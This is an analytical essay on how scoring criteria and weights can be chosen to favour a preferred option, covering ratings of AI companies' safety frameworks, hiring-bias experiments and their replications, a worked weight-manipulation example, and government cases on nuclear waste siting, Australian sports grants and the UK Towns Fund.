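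The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Even if the scoring is fair, help from people who know the criteria could raise a company's score. G42 got 90 percent for its management risk committee, a criterion on which the median was 0. Readers who distrust the result can remove G42 without changing any other company's score, though the peer ceiling would fall.

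Such corrections are possible because each published score comes with quotations from the framework, an explanation and a suggested improvement. A critic who thinks a quotation deserves 25 instead of 50 can change the number and recompute the total. The index's experts give their reasons in comments, and the institute publishes the evidence they read. But a company with a C can't find out which indicator lowered its grade or by how much.

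Readers may still take the numbers more seriously than their makers do. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the latest version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing. A designer of the site added that they help readers find the interesting parts, such as categories where companies differ most. Another commenter asked what 100 percent or 37 percent meant.

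Readers can use SaferAI's written scale to interpret a score on a single criterion. The totals are harder to interpret, because 34 percent could describe a framework that covers every subject thinly or one that covers a third of them thoroughly. The designer's argument is a good one for publishing the table, but it gives less support for putting a total at the top.

The ratings also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave 34 percent to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company released version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

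### Whether developers have responded

Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve, and cite research suggesting that companies often respond when their reputation is at stake. But during the study, xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks and weakened some commitments. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". The AI Safety Index's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

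Ratings were evidently not enough to prevent Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone would fall behind. A higher safety rating does little to offset that disadvantage.

Some frameworks did become more complete. Meta's April 2026 version covers loss of control, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, one of the four kinds of risk that SaferAI looks for. But the EU's code of practice for AI developers also requires signatories to consider manipulation. Anthropic lists manipulation in the separate framework it wrote for compliance but not in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which suggests that the law mattered more than the scores in Anthropic's case. The Future of Life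 Institute itself links the more complete frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU.

Researchers could separate the effect of ratings from the effect of the law by looking at criteria that only the ratings include. If companies' safety frameworks also improve on those criteria, and improve most at the companies that scored worst on them, the ratings probably contributed. Researchers could start with SaferAI's scores for each criterion, but someone would need to rescore the old and new versions of the frameworks together so that a change in the scorers' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the companies.

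## Choosing criteria and weights after seeing the options

Splitting bias and anchoring affect even people who have no favourite among the options. People who favour one option can also choose criteria and weights that suit it, perhaps without noticing. Most experiments on this concern hiring or university admissions, where researchers can keep the qualifications the same and change only the applicant's gender or race.

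### Criteria that follow the candidate

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated, and either a man or a woman. Participants rated whichever strengths a man had as more important for the job, but they didn't do this for a woman. They didn't see the men as tougher or better educated than women with the same description, so on a scorecard the bias would be in the weights rather than the scores.

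In a second study, the job was professor of women's studies, which people associate with women, and participants shifted the criteria to fit the female applicant. In a third, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. Committing in advance eliminated the discrimination, which suggests that the freedom to choose criteria afterwards had helped cause it.

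The participants who shifted their criteria to favour men also considered themselves more objective than others did. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen led some people to think of themselves as objective. These people then relied more on their sexist beliefs when judging applicants. The researchers argued that people who feel objective treat their own belief in something as a sign that it is true.

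*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and university admissions in which people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. *Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick) describes one of these studies, in which participants chose between a man and a woman. In one group, the man had more education and the woman had more work experience, and in the other group these qualifications were swapped. Both groups preferred the man and listed whichever qualification he had more of as the most important criterion.

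Each of these decisions looks reasonable on its own, because education and experience are both good reasons to hire somebody. The bias shows up only when groups of decisions are compared. Suppose 70 of 100 people cite education when the man has more of it, and 30 of another 100 cite it when the woman has more. If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least 40 people in every 100 would have changed their main criterion if the candidates' qualifications had been switched, but nobody can identify those people. A company that makes one release decision at a time has no second group to compare, so an outsider who reads its scorecard can't tell whether the company chose the weights before or after it formed a preference.

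People can justify a preference through their choice of weights only when the criteria conflict. In a 2002 experiment on university admissions, Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner found that prejudiced White participants didn't discriminate between Black and White applicants who were strong on every measure or weak on every measure. These participants did discriminate when applicants were strong on one measure and weak on another, and they weighted the two measures in ways that justified it. Shortlists tend to contain many such conflicts once the dominated options are gone.

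Requiring people to give reasons may not help. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that lawyers can't reject jurors because of their race, and courts now commonly ask lawyers to explain suspicious rejections. Gawronski and colleagues cite experiments in which race influenced which jurors practising lawyers and advanced law students rejected, but they never mentioned race when giving their reasons. A written justification for each weight on a release scorecard would have the same weakness, because people can find plausible reasons for almost any weight.

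### Replications that went the other way

These results are less secure than their frequent citation suggests. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police chief study with a much stronger design and combined it with materials from the 2007 follow-up. They registered their predictions in advance, and none of the original effects replicated. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on which criteria people considered important. Male participants preferred the female applicant, and female participants had no consistent preference.

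Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 predicted that men would discriminate against the female applicant. On average, the forecasters expected men to favour the male applicant by 0.36 standard deviations, but men favoured the female applicant by 0.13. They expected women to favour the male applicant by 0.11, and the actual preference was 0.02.

Close replications of a well-known 2012 study of hiring in science produced a similar reversal. *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing*, written by the replicators, reports that the original study found bias against women, while the replications found bias against men.

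The change has several possible explanations. The original experiments on the police chief had small samples, so their results may have been flukes. Attitudes to women at work have also changed since 2005. And people who take part in many experiments may recognise the purpose of such a study and avoid looking sexist. Tierney and colleagues find the most support for this last explanation, because participants who had done a similar study before tended to favour the woman.

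The replication is better evidence about gender preferences than about how people choose weights. People can bend criteria towards a favourite only if they have one, and the participants as a group no longer preferred the man. One result even fits the idea of shifting criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective chose criteria that favoured the female applicant, whereas in the original study such participants chose criteria that favoured the man. In neither study was feeling objective associated with using the same criteria for everyone. A committee's assurance that it weighed the options impartially is therefore weak evidence that it did.

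The replication also left out the experiment on committing to criteria, so it neither supports nor undermines that result. It is reasonable to believe that people sometimes choose weights to fit a preference, particularly when good criteria conflict, but not to assume that the effect is large or appears in every group. None of these experiments involved people with money or a launch date at stake. Such people have a stronger motive to choose criteria that favor the option they prefer, but their colleagues and rivals also have more reason to check their work.

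### Calculating which options can win

For any table of scores, anyone can calculate how high the choice of weights could rank a favoured option. In 2018 Yucheng Dong and colleagues named the practice of setting weights to get a desired ranking "strategic weight manipulation", and worked out how to find the best and worst rank each option can reach. The simplest version of the problem is to determine whether any permitted weights put a chosen option first.

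Suppose a developer wants an outside firm to test its new model for dangerous abilities. Four firms bid, and a committee scores each firm from 0 to 10 on each of three criteria.

| Firm | Skill | Independence | Speed | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | **6.33** |
| B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.00 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.67 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |

The product manager wants Firm C, because a fast test means an early launch. To find out whether any weights would give C the contract, the committee looks for the weights that make the number t as large as possible, under three conditions:

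- C's total exceeds every other firm's total by at least t.
- The weights add up to 1.
- Each weight stays within the limits the committee has set for it.

If the largest possible t is above zero, some permitted weights put C first, and if it is below zero, none do. Finding the largest t is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary spreadsheet software solves almost instantly, and the committee can repeat it for each firm.

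If the only limit on the weights is that they can't be negative, C can win, but it needs more than about 41 percent of the weight on speed. For example, weights of 0.20 on skill, 0.35 on independence and 0.45 on speed give C 6.25, A 6.05 and B 5.95. The product manager could easily defend those weights. Giving independence more than an equal share helps C because it takes weight away from skill, where A is strongest, but the committee might see it as a sign that the manager is being careful.

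Firm D can't win under any weights, although no other firm beats it on every criterion. The averages of A's and B's scores are 6.5 on skill, 7 on independence and 5 on speed, which match or exceed D's scores on all three. D's total therefore can't be higher than the average of A's and B's totals, and at least one of those firms always scores as high as D or higher. D can't tie for first either, because its total equals that average only if speed has all the weight, and then A beats it by 6 to 5. The same test works for any table. An option can finish alone in first place under some set of weights unless a mixture of the others, in fixed proportions, scores at least as high on every criterion.

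This is a reason to be careful with weighted sums even when nobody is cheating. A committee may well prefer a firm with no serious weakness, but if that firm's scores look like D's, no honest choice of weights can express the preference. The committee would need a gate or a different rule for combining scores.

Limits on the weights reduce the number of possible winners:

| Limits on every weight | Firms that can come first |
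|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, B, C |
| 0.20 to 0.45 | A, B, C |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | A, B |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | A |

The second row still allows every winner that the first row allows, so a limit can look restrictive and exclude nobody. If the committee agrees on limits of 0.25 to 0.40 before the bids arrive, those limits rule out C but not B. Shifting five percentage points of weight from skill to independence, starting from equal weights, is enough to put B ahead of A. To report this honestly, the committee would say that the scores rule out C and D, and that it chose between A and B on other grounds or by a close judgment about independence.

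To set the limits, each member could write down their own weights before seeing any bids. The lowest and highest weights for each criterion would become its limits, so the limits would reflect actual disagreement. If members choose the limits after the scores are in, they can manipulate them just as they can manipulate weights, because someone who wants C can argue for a maximum of 0.45 instead of 0.40.

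If the developer publishes the scores, outsiders can do the same calculation and see how much the choice of weights mattered, though this won't reveal anyone's motives. If one firm wins under every reasonable set of weights, the choice among them didn't affect the result, and critics should look at the scores instead. But if any of three firms could win depending on the weights, the weights decided the contract, and the committee should have to show when it chose them.

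### What advance commitment prevents

Committing to weights in advance stops people from choosing weights to make their favourite option win. It also protects an honest committee, which otherwise could not prove that it hadn't done this. Uhlmann and Cohen's third study is direct evidence that committing in advance can work, but the bias in their first study failed to replicate, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

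Other research gives better support, though it concerns how people judge evidence, not how they choose between options. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole examined whether people change their minds more readily if they commit to a prediction or a standard before seeing new results. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed one of his studies, in which a large sample judged studies comparing day care with care at home. People who had not committed to methodological standards beforehand criticised the methods of studies whose results contradicted their beliefs, but this bias disappeared among those who had.

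The study also tested whether people favour what they want to be true or what they already believe. Some participants believed home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier, smaller study found that such parents favoured whichever research method supported day care. In Ebersole's data, these participants favoured the method that supported their belief in home care.

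A committee with no financial interest in the result may still need to commit to its criteria and weights in advance. Staff may sincerely believe that a model is safe or dangerous and give more weight to the test results that support that belief. Replacing employees with independent experts would remove the financial interest, but the experts would also have beliefs about the model's safety.

A commitment to criteria and weights is meaningful only if people make it before they know the options, not just before they add up the scores. A manager who knows that Firm C will bid and that it is fast can argue for a high weight on speed without seeing any scores. Someone outside the committee should also hold a dated copy of the commitment. Otherwise the committee can write several sets of weights and later present the convenient one.

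### Ways around fixed weights

A committee that can't change the weights can still change what they apply to, most easily when the criteria are vague. For example, if it fixed a weight for "quality" in advance, it can decide after reading the bids that quality mostly means fast delivery. To commit to a weight, the committee therefore also has to commit to what the criterion covers and what low and high scores look like.

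Biased scores are harder to prevent. Gawronski and colleagues describe a manager who carefully chooses the criteria for a promotion, including assertiveness, then scores two employees who both got angry about a missed deadline. The manager sees the man's anger as assertive and the woman's as volatile, so the man scores higher even though the criterion was the same for both. They add that this kind of bias is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, a student's race may affect how a teacher judges an essay but has little effect on whether the teacher marks a sum as correct.

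In the example of the testing firms, small changes in the scores would change the winner. With equal weights, A leads C by a total of two points across the three criteria. If the scorers raise C's skill from 4 to 5 and its independence from 4 to 6, C wins with an average of 6.67 to A's 6.33. The reviewers and security professionals in earlier studies commonly disagreed about the same case by at least as much as either change. Strict control of the weights could make the problem worse if it leads people to manipulate the scores instead, because outsiders need detailed knowledge to spot that.

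Hiding the identity of the options from scorers helps when possible. The title of Celniker's (2022) dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, states the benefit for people judging research. A developer can give its graders answers from several models without saying which model is up for release. It can't hide the identity of a release plan, because scorers have to assess the plan itself. It can instead give different criteria to different scorers and withhold the weights, so that no scorer knows how many points a favourite needs.

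The choice of options can also decide the result. If a committee has agreed to use equal weights, it will choose A, but someone who prefers B can keep A off the shortlist, perhaps by adding a requirement that A doesn't meet. The committee should therefore also agree in advance who may propose options and which requirements can exclude one. If it records the rejected options with at least rough scores, others can check whether one of them would have won.

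### When new information justifies new weights

Strictly committing to criteria and weights in advance has a drawback, because people sometimes learn what they value by seeing the options. As noted earlier, people tend to list only about half of the objectives they later recognise as relevant. If one bidder offers to publish its test results and nobody on the committee had thought of asking for this, the committee should score all four firms on publication and give it a weight, rather than ignore the offer for the sake of consistency.

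Changes in circumstances can justify new weights too. Suppose that, after the bids arrive, the government announces that developers must repeat these tests after every update to a model. Speed would then matter more than the committee had thought, and the committee might reasonably raise its weight from 33 to 45 percent, which is enough for C to win if the remaining weight is split suitably. The product manager would have wanted the same change without the announcement, but the committee can now point to a fact it didn't know before, and someone who hasn't seen the bids can judge how much that fact matters.

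New information about the options' scores is usually not a good reason to change the weights. Learning that C is weak on independence doesn't change how much independence matters. One exception is when the weights depended on a range that turned out to be wrong. If the committee expected the firms to take between a week and a year, and all of them take about a month, it should rescale the weight on speed as described earlier.

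A surprising test result is a harder case, because it can be a legitimate reason to trust the test less. Tierney and colleagues note that judging evidence partly by prior beliefs is arguably rational. For example, an assessor might be 90 percent sure that a model is safe and 70 percent sure that a new test is sound, where a sound test is right nine times in ten and an unsound one is right half the time. If the test reports that the model is dangerous, the rules of probability imply that the assessor's confidence in the test should fall from 70 to 46 percent. But confidence that the model is safe should also fall, from 90 to 72 percent. An assessor who lowers the weight on the test but remains just as sure about the model is using doubt about the test as an excuse to ignore its result.

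Assessors can make this easier to handle by writing down beforehand what would show that a test is unsound, such as the model failing to understand the instructions. They can then check for those faults whatever the result. If they check only after bad news, they will throw out more unwelcome results than welcome ones, even if every fault they find is real.

A committee that changes its weights can publish the results under both the old and new weights, along with the date of the change and the reason for it. If the ranking stays the same, the change needs little defence. If a different option comes first, readers can judge whether the reason justifies the change. The committee can also ask someone who doesn't know the scores to set the new weight.

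## Public decisions in which the score and the choice parted

A committee can keep the weights it fixed in advance and still choose an option that didn't score highest. Governments have done this in at least three ways. In 1986 the US Department of Energy scored five possible sites for a nuclear waste repository, then recombined the criteria without cost and got a different ranking. In 2018 and 2019 an Australian minister's office ignored the scores on applications for sports grants and made its own selection. In 2019 UK officials sorted towns into bands, largely by score, and gave ministers discretion over which towns to choose in most bands.

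Outsiders need the results on every criterion to see that someone has recombined the criteria. They need the recommendation from before the decision makers intervened to see that someone has ignored the score. When people choose among options in the same band, outsiders need the reasons for preferring one option to the others.

### Five sites for nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Department of Energy responsible for finding a place to bury highly radioactive waste. The Department had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for detailed study, which meant sinking shafts to the depth of the future repository. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the cost of each study at up to $1 billion.

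In December 1984 the Department published a draft ranking based on simple methods. After numerous comments on those methods, it carried out the full weighted analysis in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Policy Act (Section 112)* (1986). The analysts divided the repository's life at closure, when workers would seal the shafts. Two postclosure measures covered harm to people's health, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the following 90,000. As a stand-in for harm, the analysts estimated how much radioactive material would escape, compared with the legal limit. Fourteen preclosure measures covered the years before:

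- Eight counted deaths. They separated radiation from other causes, workers from the public, and the repository from the transport of waste.
- Three covered damage to scenery, to plants and animals, and to historic sites.
- One covered social and economic disruption.
- Two covered the cost of the repository and of transport.

Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, report that five of the Department's managers supplied the value judgments. These produced two scores out of 100 for each site, which the analysts combined with a weight k:

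composite = k × postclosure score + (1 − k) × preclosure score

With k = 0.5, which weights safety before and after closure equally, Yucca Mountain in Nevada scores 87.6, Richton in Mississippi 85.0, Deaf Smith in Texas 83.4, Davis Canyon in Utah 80.6 and Hanford in Washington State 74.1. The order hardly depends on k, because every site scored between 99.76 and 99.99 after closure. Even Hanford would release only 0.2 percent of the legal limit over 10,000 years. Yucca Mountain led Richton by 5.1 points before closure and trailed it by about 0.01 afterwards, so Richton could overtake it only if postclosure safety had well over 99 percent of the weight. Hanford came last on both scores, so it ranks last for any k.

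On May 28, 1986, Secretary of Energy John Herrington announced that the Department would study Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, pointed out that these were the top three sites in the 1984 draft, in which Deaf Smith and Hanford had tied for second. The Department had since adopted a new method that ranked the sites differently, but it chose the same three.

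### The Department's case for Hanford

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) explains the choice by regrouping the preclosure measures. These are the sites' ranks on each grouping, with 1 as the best:

| Site | Rock | Health and safety (8 measures) | Environment and society (4) | Cost (2) | All 14 | All except cost (12) |
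|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | Tuff | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Richton | Salt | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deaf Smith | Salt | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Davis Canyon | Salt | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hanford | Basalt | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The sites rank in the same order on all 14 measures combined as on cost alone, where the best and worst sites differed by $4.38 billion. The Department objected that its siting guidelines placed cost among the least important preclosure considerations. Without the two cost measures, Hanford rises from last to first, and the top three are the sites the Department chose.

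But leaving out cost didn't make safety decisive. Without cost, the sites ranked in the same order as they did on the four measures of environment and society, on which Hanford did best. Hanford was last on health and safety before closure and on safety after it. The choice of criteria determined the ranking here, and Dobes and Bennett complain that analysts have no theory for making that choice.

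When the Department appealed to its guidelines, it also didn't take into account how much the sites differed on each criterion, as swing weighting is meant to do. It did consider this for safety after closure, the most important consideration under the guidelines, but concluded that the sites were too similar for safety to separate them. On cost, they differed by billions of dollars. Even if cost deserved less weight than the managers had given it, it could still have had some, and the recommendation includes no ranking of the sites on that basis.

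The Department also argued that its cost estimates were preliminary and that discounting spending decades ahead would shrink Hanford's disadvantage. Those are good reasons to recalculate the costs but weaker reasons to drop them, because in the Department's own sensitivity analyses, cost still dominated the preclosure ranking across the range of high and low estimates.

A better argument was that the Department was choosing sites to study, not a site to build on. The studies would cost about the same everywhere, and the Department would build at an expensive site only if the results justified the expense. But this also makes Hanford less worth studying, because if cost counts in the final choice, the Department would build there only if Hanford turned out much better than the cheaper sites or those sites failed.

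If all three sites were in salt and salt proved unsuitable, the Department would have to start again, so the law required it to recommend sites in different kinds of rock "to the extent practicable". Only three of the ten possible sets of three sites contain three kinds of rock, and all of them include both Yucca Mountain and Hanford. If the Department had made three kinds of rock a requirement, it could have included Hanford without saying anything about cost. It would then have used the scores only to choose the salt site.

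Richton had the higher composite score, but the Department preferred Deaf Smith, partly because Deaf Smith ranked in the top three on most combinations of measures, while Richton ranged from first to fourth. Consistency is a reasonable argument for a site, but the two were close, and their order depended on cost. The Department used the rock requirement only at the end, to confirm a set of sites it had already chosen by other means. That requirement was the strongest reason for studying Hanford, and the Department should have applied it first.

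### What the outside tests found

A board of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed how the U.S. Department of Energy had applied the method. According to the Department, the board said that the heavy dependence on cost reinforced its view that the method was mainly useful "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision", rather than to make it. The Department took this as apparent support for putting other considerations ahead of cost. But the comment supports only the idea that officials should make the final choice themselves, because it would have applied equally well if they had kept cost in and chosen the top three.

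Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who had consulted for the Department, examined how well each set of three sites worked as a combination, which the scores didn't measure. The Department had warned that the three highest-scoring sites might not be the best combination. Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, says that it still decided without analysing the combinations. He estimated that another set of three was better than the chosen one by the equivalent of $100 million to $400 million.

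That loss is small compared with the $4.38 billion range in costs, probably because the Department would build at only one of the three sites, and not necessarily the most expensive. Keeney found that studying the sites one after another instead of all at once would save much more, the equivalent of $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion. At $1 billion per study, this is close to the cost of the two studies the Department could avoid if the first site proved suitable. The argument over which three sites to choose had distracted from the question of whether to study three at once.

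To test the value judgments, Weiner and Quiggle kept the Department's estimates of each site's effects but replaced the managers' values with those of 15 students at a college in Washington State. At least three students judged each measure.

| Site | Preclosure score, managers | Preclosure score, students | Postclosure score, managers | Postclosure score, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 75.2 | 68.0 | 99.98 | 84.0 |
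| Richton | 70.1 | 71.3 | 99.99 | 85.0 |
| Deaf Smith | 66.9 | 70.3 | 99.98 | 84.1 |
| Davis Canyon | 61.3 | 55.8 | 99.99 | 86.2 |
| Hanford | 48.5 | 57.7 | 99.76 | 82.2 |

The students cared much less about cost than the managers did, and some couldn't name an amount that would be too much. Their values raised Hanford only from fifth to fourth for the period before closure. It scored below Richton, Deaf Smith and Yucca Mountain both before and after closure, so no weighting of the two periods could put it ahead of them. The two groups' values put different sites first, but with equal weights on the two periods both put the same three sites at the top, and Hanford isn't among them. Fifteen students can't represent the public, but their answers show that people could care far less about cost than the managers and still not favour Hanford, which the Department could put first only by ignoring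 cost altogether.

### What Washington State alleged and what the documents establish

Nevada and Texas sued within two days of the announcement, and a Washington official said his state would challenge the choice of Hanford as arbitrary. In a January 1987 report to Congress, which appears in the papers of the Washington State Nuclear Waste Board (1987), the state called the selection process flawed and politically based. It said congressional subcommittees had reported "conclusive evidence" in October 1986 that the Department had distorted and disregarded its own scientific analysis to support choosing Hanford. The state also cited a report in which Keeney found Hanford the least desirable site, judging that its slight advantages for the environment and local communities didn't make up for its much higher costs and greater effects on health.

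The state, which was fighting the Department in court, gave the subcommittees' conclusion in its summary but not their evidence. The Department's own documents show that it departed from the composite ranking, but not that it distorted the scores. The Department openly reported that Hanford came last.

Its motive is harder to determine. Officials may have wanted the 1984 sites all along and looked for a combination of measures that restored them. The two rankings may also agree for an innocent reason, if the simple methods of 1984 gave cost little influence, as the guidelines did. Some of the suspicion came from Herrington's decision, announced the same day, to postpone the search for a second repository indefinitely. The Radioactive Exchange reports that Congressman Edward Markey promised to investigate whether election-year politics motivated the postponement, and that a Texas official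 took it as proof that politics had driven the whole siting process.

Because the scores were published, reporters at the press conference could ask why the Department had picked the site that came fifth, even though the head of the waste programme declined to rank the three chosen sites. Critics could also see exactly which measures the Department had removed. The Department was less candid in its recommendation, which called the chosen sites an "order of preference" drawn from the analysis. It had reached that order by setting aside the most important part of the analysis.

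After Congress changed the law in 1987, the Department studied only Yucca Mountain. That site had the highest composite score, but this does not show that the score determined the choice. Weiner and Quiggle say that no methodical analysis guided the decision, which apparently rested on political feasibility.

### Australia's sports grants

In August 2018 Sport Australia, a government agency, invited applications for grants to improve local sports facilities. It published the criteria and their weights: 50 percent for participation in sport, 25 percent for community need, and 25 percent for the project's design and delivery. It received 2,056 applications requesting a total of A$397 million and scored each eligible one out of 100. The Minister for Sport awarded A$100 million to 684 projects in three rounds. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the cut-off would have been 74 if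 the money had gone to the highest-scoring applications. Of the 684 successful applications, 417 scored below that.

The minister's office had been making its own selection from Sport Australia's spreadsheets. It gave priority to marginal seats held by the governing Coalition and to seats held by others that the Coalition was targeting in the 2019 election. In November 2018 it drew up a first list of 196 projects, with a minimum score of 60. Above that minimum, it was more lenient towards the seats it had prioritised. Of the 114 projects on the list in marginal or targeted seats, 25 percent scored below 70, compared with 6 percent of the 82 projects elsewhere. The minister later went below the minimum and approved projects with scores as low as 39.

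How far the decision departed from the recommendation depends on which recommendation you compare it with. In the first round, Sport Australia's board endorsed 426 projects, but the agency never sent that list to the minister. After receiving a list from the minister's office, the agency rewrote its own to match more closely. It didn't tell the minister in its formal advice that the board had endorsed a different list.

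| Round | Grants approved | Not on Sport Australia's original list | Not on its list after it heard from the minister's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 224 | 91 (41%) | 9 (4%) |
| February 2019 | 232 | 162 (70%) | 124 (53%) |
| April 2019 | 228 | 167 (73%) | 167 (73%) |

Someone who had only the formal advice from December would think that the minister almost always followed her officials. In February the match was exact. After revising its list once, the agency gave final advice that contained the same 232 projects the minister approved, with a note that she had requested amendments. It submitted its own recommendations and left her to replace them only in April. An organisation that wants an accurate count of its overrides therefore has to keep the first recommendation, with its date, as well as the one that reached the decision maker.

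The bias appeared when the auditors separated safe seats from contested ones. Targeted seats got A$13.0 million, compared with the A$9.2 million they would have received on merit. The Coalition's marginal seats got 9 percent more than they would have on merit, and its safer seats got 14 percent less. A comparison by party would also have missed this pattern. Coalition seats received 60 percent of the approved projects, less than the 66 percent that Sport Australia's assessors had recommended for them, while the opposition Labor Party's seats received more than recommended. The minister's chief of staff told the auditors that the office had wanted a spread of projects that people could see as fair.

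Sport Australia's scores were open to criticism. Only one person assessed the merit of 47 percent of the applications, and the agency skipped a planned check on large disagreements between assessors, so a project with 73 points may not have been worse than one with 75. The agency's own list also departed from the published rules, because it ranked small, medium and large grants separately. An applicant asking for up to A$50,000 could get onto the list with 62 points, while one asking for more than A$200,000 generally needed over 87.

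A minister could have had good reasons to depart from these scores. But the office didn't record why it chose one project over another, and electoral considerations don't explain every choice. Seven applications that scored 90 or more, with at least satisfactory results on every part of the assessment, received nothing, although five of them were in marginal or targeted seats. In the targeted seat of Braddon, the application with the highest score, 93, also failed in all three rounds.

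The programme's guidelines allowed for "other factors" beyond the application. When the auditors asked what these were, the chief of staff listed 14, none of them specified in the guidelines. One was whether a project had funding from elsewhere, which the office could treat as a reason to refuse a grant even though the published rules offered extra points for it. A clause that broad lets decision makers say they followed the rules whatever they decide. The office used another clause, about emerging issues, to invite nine new or revised applications in March 2019, six months after the deadline. The minister approved all nine, although eight had scored between 40 and 71 and the auditors found nothing to show that they addressed an emerging issue.

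In this case the published weights hid the gap between the scores and the choices. Applicants had good reason to believe that half of their result depended on participation in sport, and Sport Australia couldn't tell unsuccessful applicants the real reason they had failed. The audit came after a Coalition candidate who wasn't yet in parliament presented a bowling club with a cheque for its grant, which led an opposition politician to ask for an investigation. The auditors could measure the gap because Sport Australia had kept a score for every application. In 2021 a Senate committee recommended that the Senate order the release of the full list of applicants and scores. The Australian Government (2026) only "notes" this and the committee's eight other recommendations, because it says too much time has passed for a substantive response.

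### The UK Towns Fund

The UK's Towns Fund gave ministers discretion by design. In 2019 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government wanted to choose about 100 struggling English towns, each of which could then bid for up to £25 million, or more in exceptional cases. The National Audit Office's *Review of the Town Deals selection process* (2020) describes how officials first excluded the half of England's 1,082 towns with the least income deprivation. They scored the other 541 on seven criteria and calculated a total out of 10:

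total = 3 × income deprivation + 2 × fit with other government programmes + skills deprivation + productivity + exposure to Brexit + recent economic shocks + investment opportunity

Scores on each criterion ran from 0 to 1. The officials gave more weight to criteria for which they thought they had better data on individual towns, but this doesn't fully explain the weights. They used their own judgment to assess each town's economic shocks, investment opportunities and fit with other programmes, yet they gave fit twice as much weight as either of the other two.

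The officials then sorted the towns into three bands and told ministers how much explanation each choice would need.

| Band | Towns in the band | Towns chosen | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 40 | 40 | None |
| Medium priority | 318 | 49 | Brief |
| Low priority | 183 | 12 | Strong |

Some of this was good practice. The officials put a town in the top band only if its score stayed about the same under other weights, so ministers had no discretion where the evidence was clearest. Requiring stronger reasons for choosing towns in lower bands also allows overrides but makes them harder.

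But officials filled the top band region by region, so Telford got in with only the 92nd-highest score in the country, while 49 towns with higher scores were in the medium band. They put most towns with fewer than 15,000 people in the bottom band, including Immingham, which had the 23rd-highest score. The UK government's *Towns Fund selection process*, a summary of the advice from the ministry's accounting officer, says the top band ensured that the fund reached "the most deserving places", which is true only if "deserving" means high-scoring for the region.

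Ministers chose every town in the top band and filled the other 61 places from the 501 towns in the two lower bands. Their choices in both lower bands covered a wide range of scores. They also departed from the officials' regional allocation, which was meant to favour regions with greater need. The North East got seven towns instead of the recommended 11, and the East Midlands got 19 instead of 14. Officials reviewed and accepted the final list because ministers had chosen every high-priority town, recorded reasons for the others, and kept the focus on needier regions.

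The recorded reasons did little to constrain ministers' choices. For the medium band, ministers gave reasons for each region, not each town. The East Midlands entry discusses Boston and Skegness, which were in the top band and needed no explanation, but omits four of the 12 medium-band towns ministers had chosen there. It also calls Lincoln the largest town selected, although ministers had chosen Northampton and Milton Keynes, which are larger.

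Ministers gave a separate reason for choosing each of the 12 low-priority towns, but opposite facts could count in a town's favour. They chose Cheadle partly because it had strong motorway links, and Glastonbury partly because its transport links were poor. Either reason can be sensible, but using both resembles how people behaved in the hiring experiments, where they valued whichever qualification their preferred candidate had.

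The National Audit Office only set out the facts, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher. *Selecting towns for the Towns Fund* (2020), the committee's report, concludes that the selection was "not impartial" and that the reasons given for choices in the medium band rested on sweeping assumptions. The ministry replied that all 541 towns were relatively needy, that ministers had wanted a mixture of places, and that open competition would have favoured towns with more experience of writing bids. These are fair arguments for letting ministers choose, but they don't explain why ministers chose one needy town over another.

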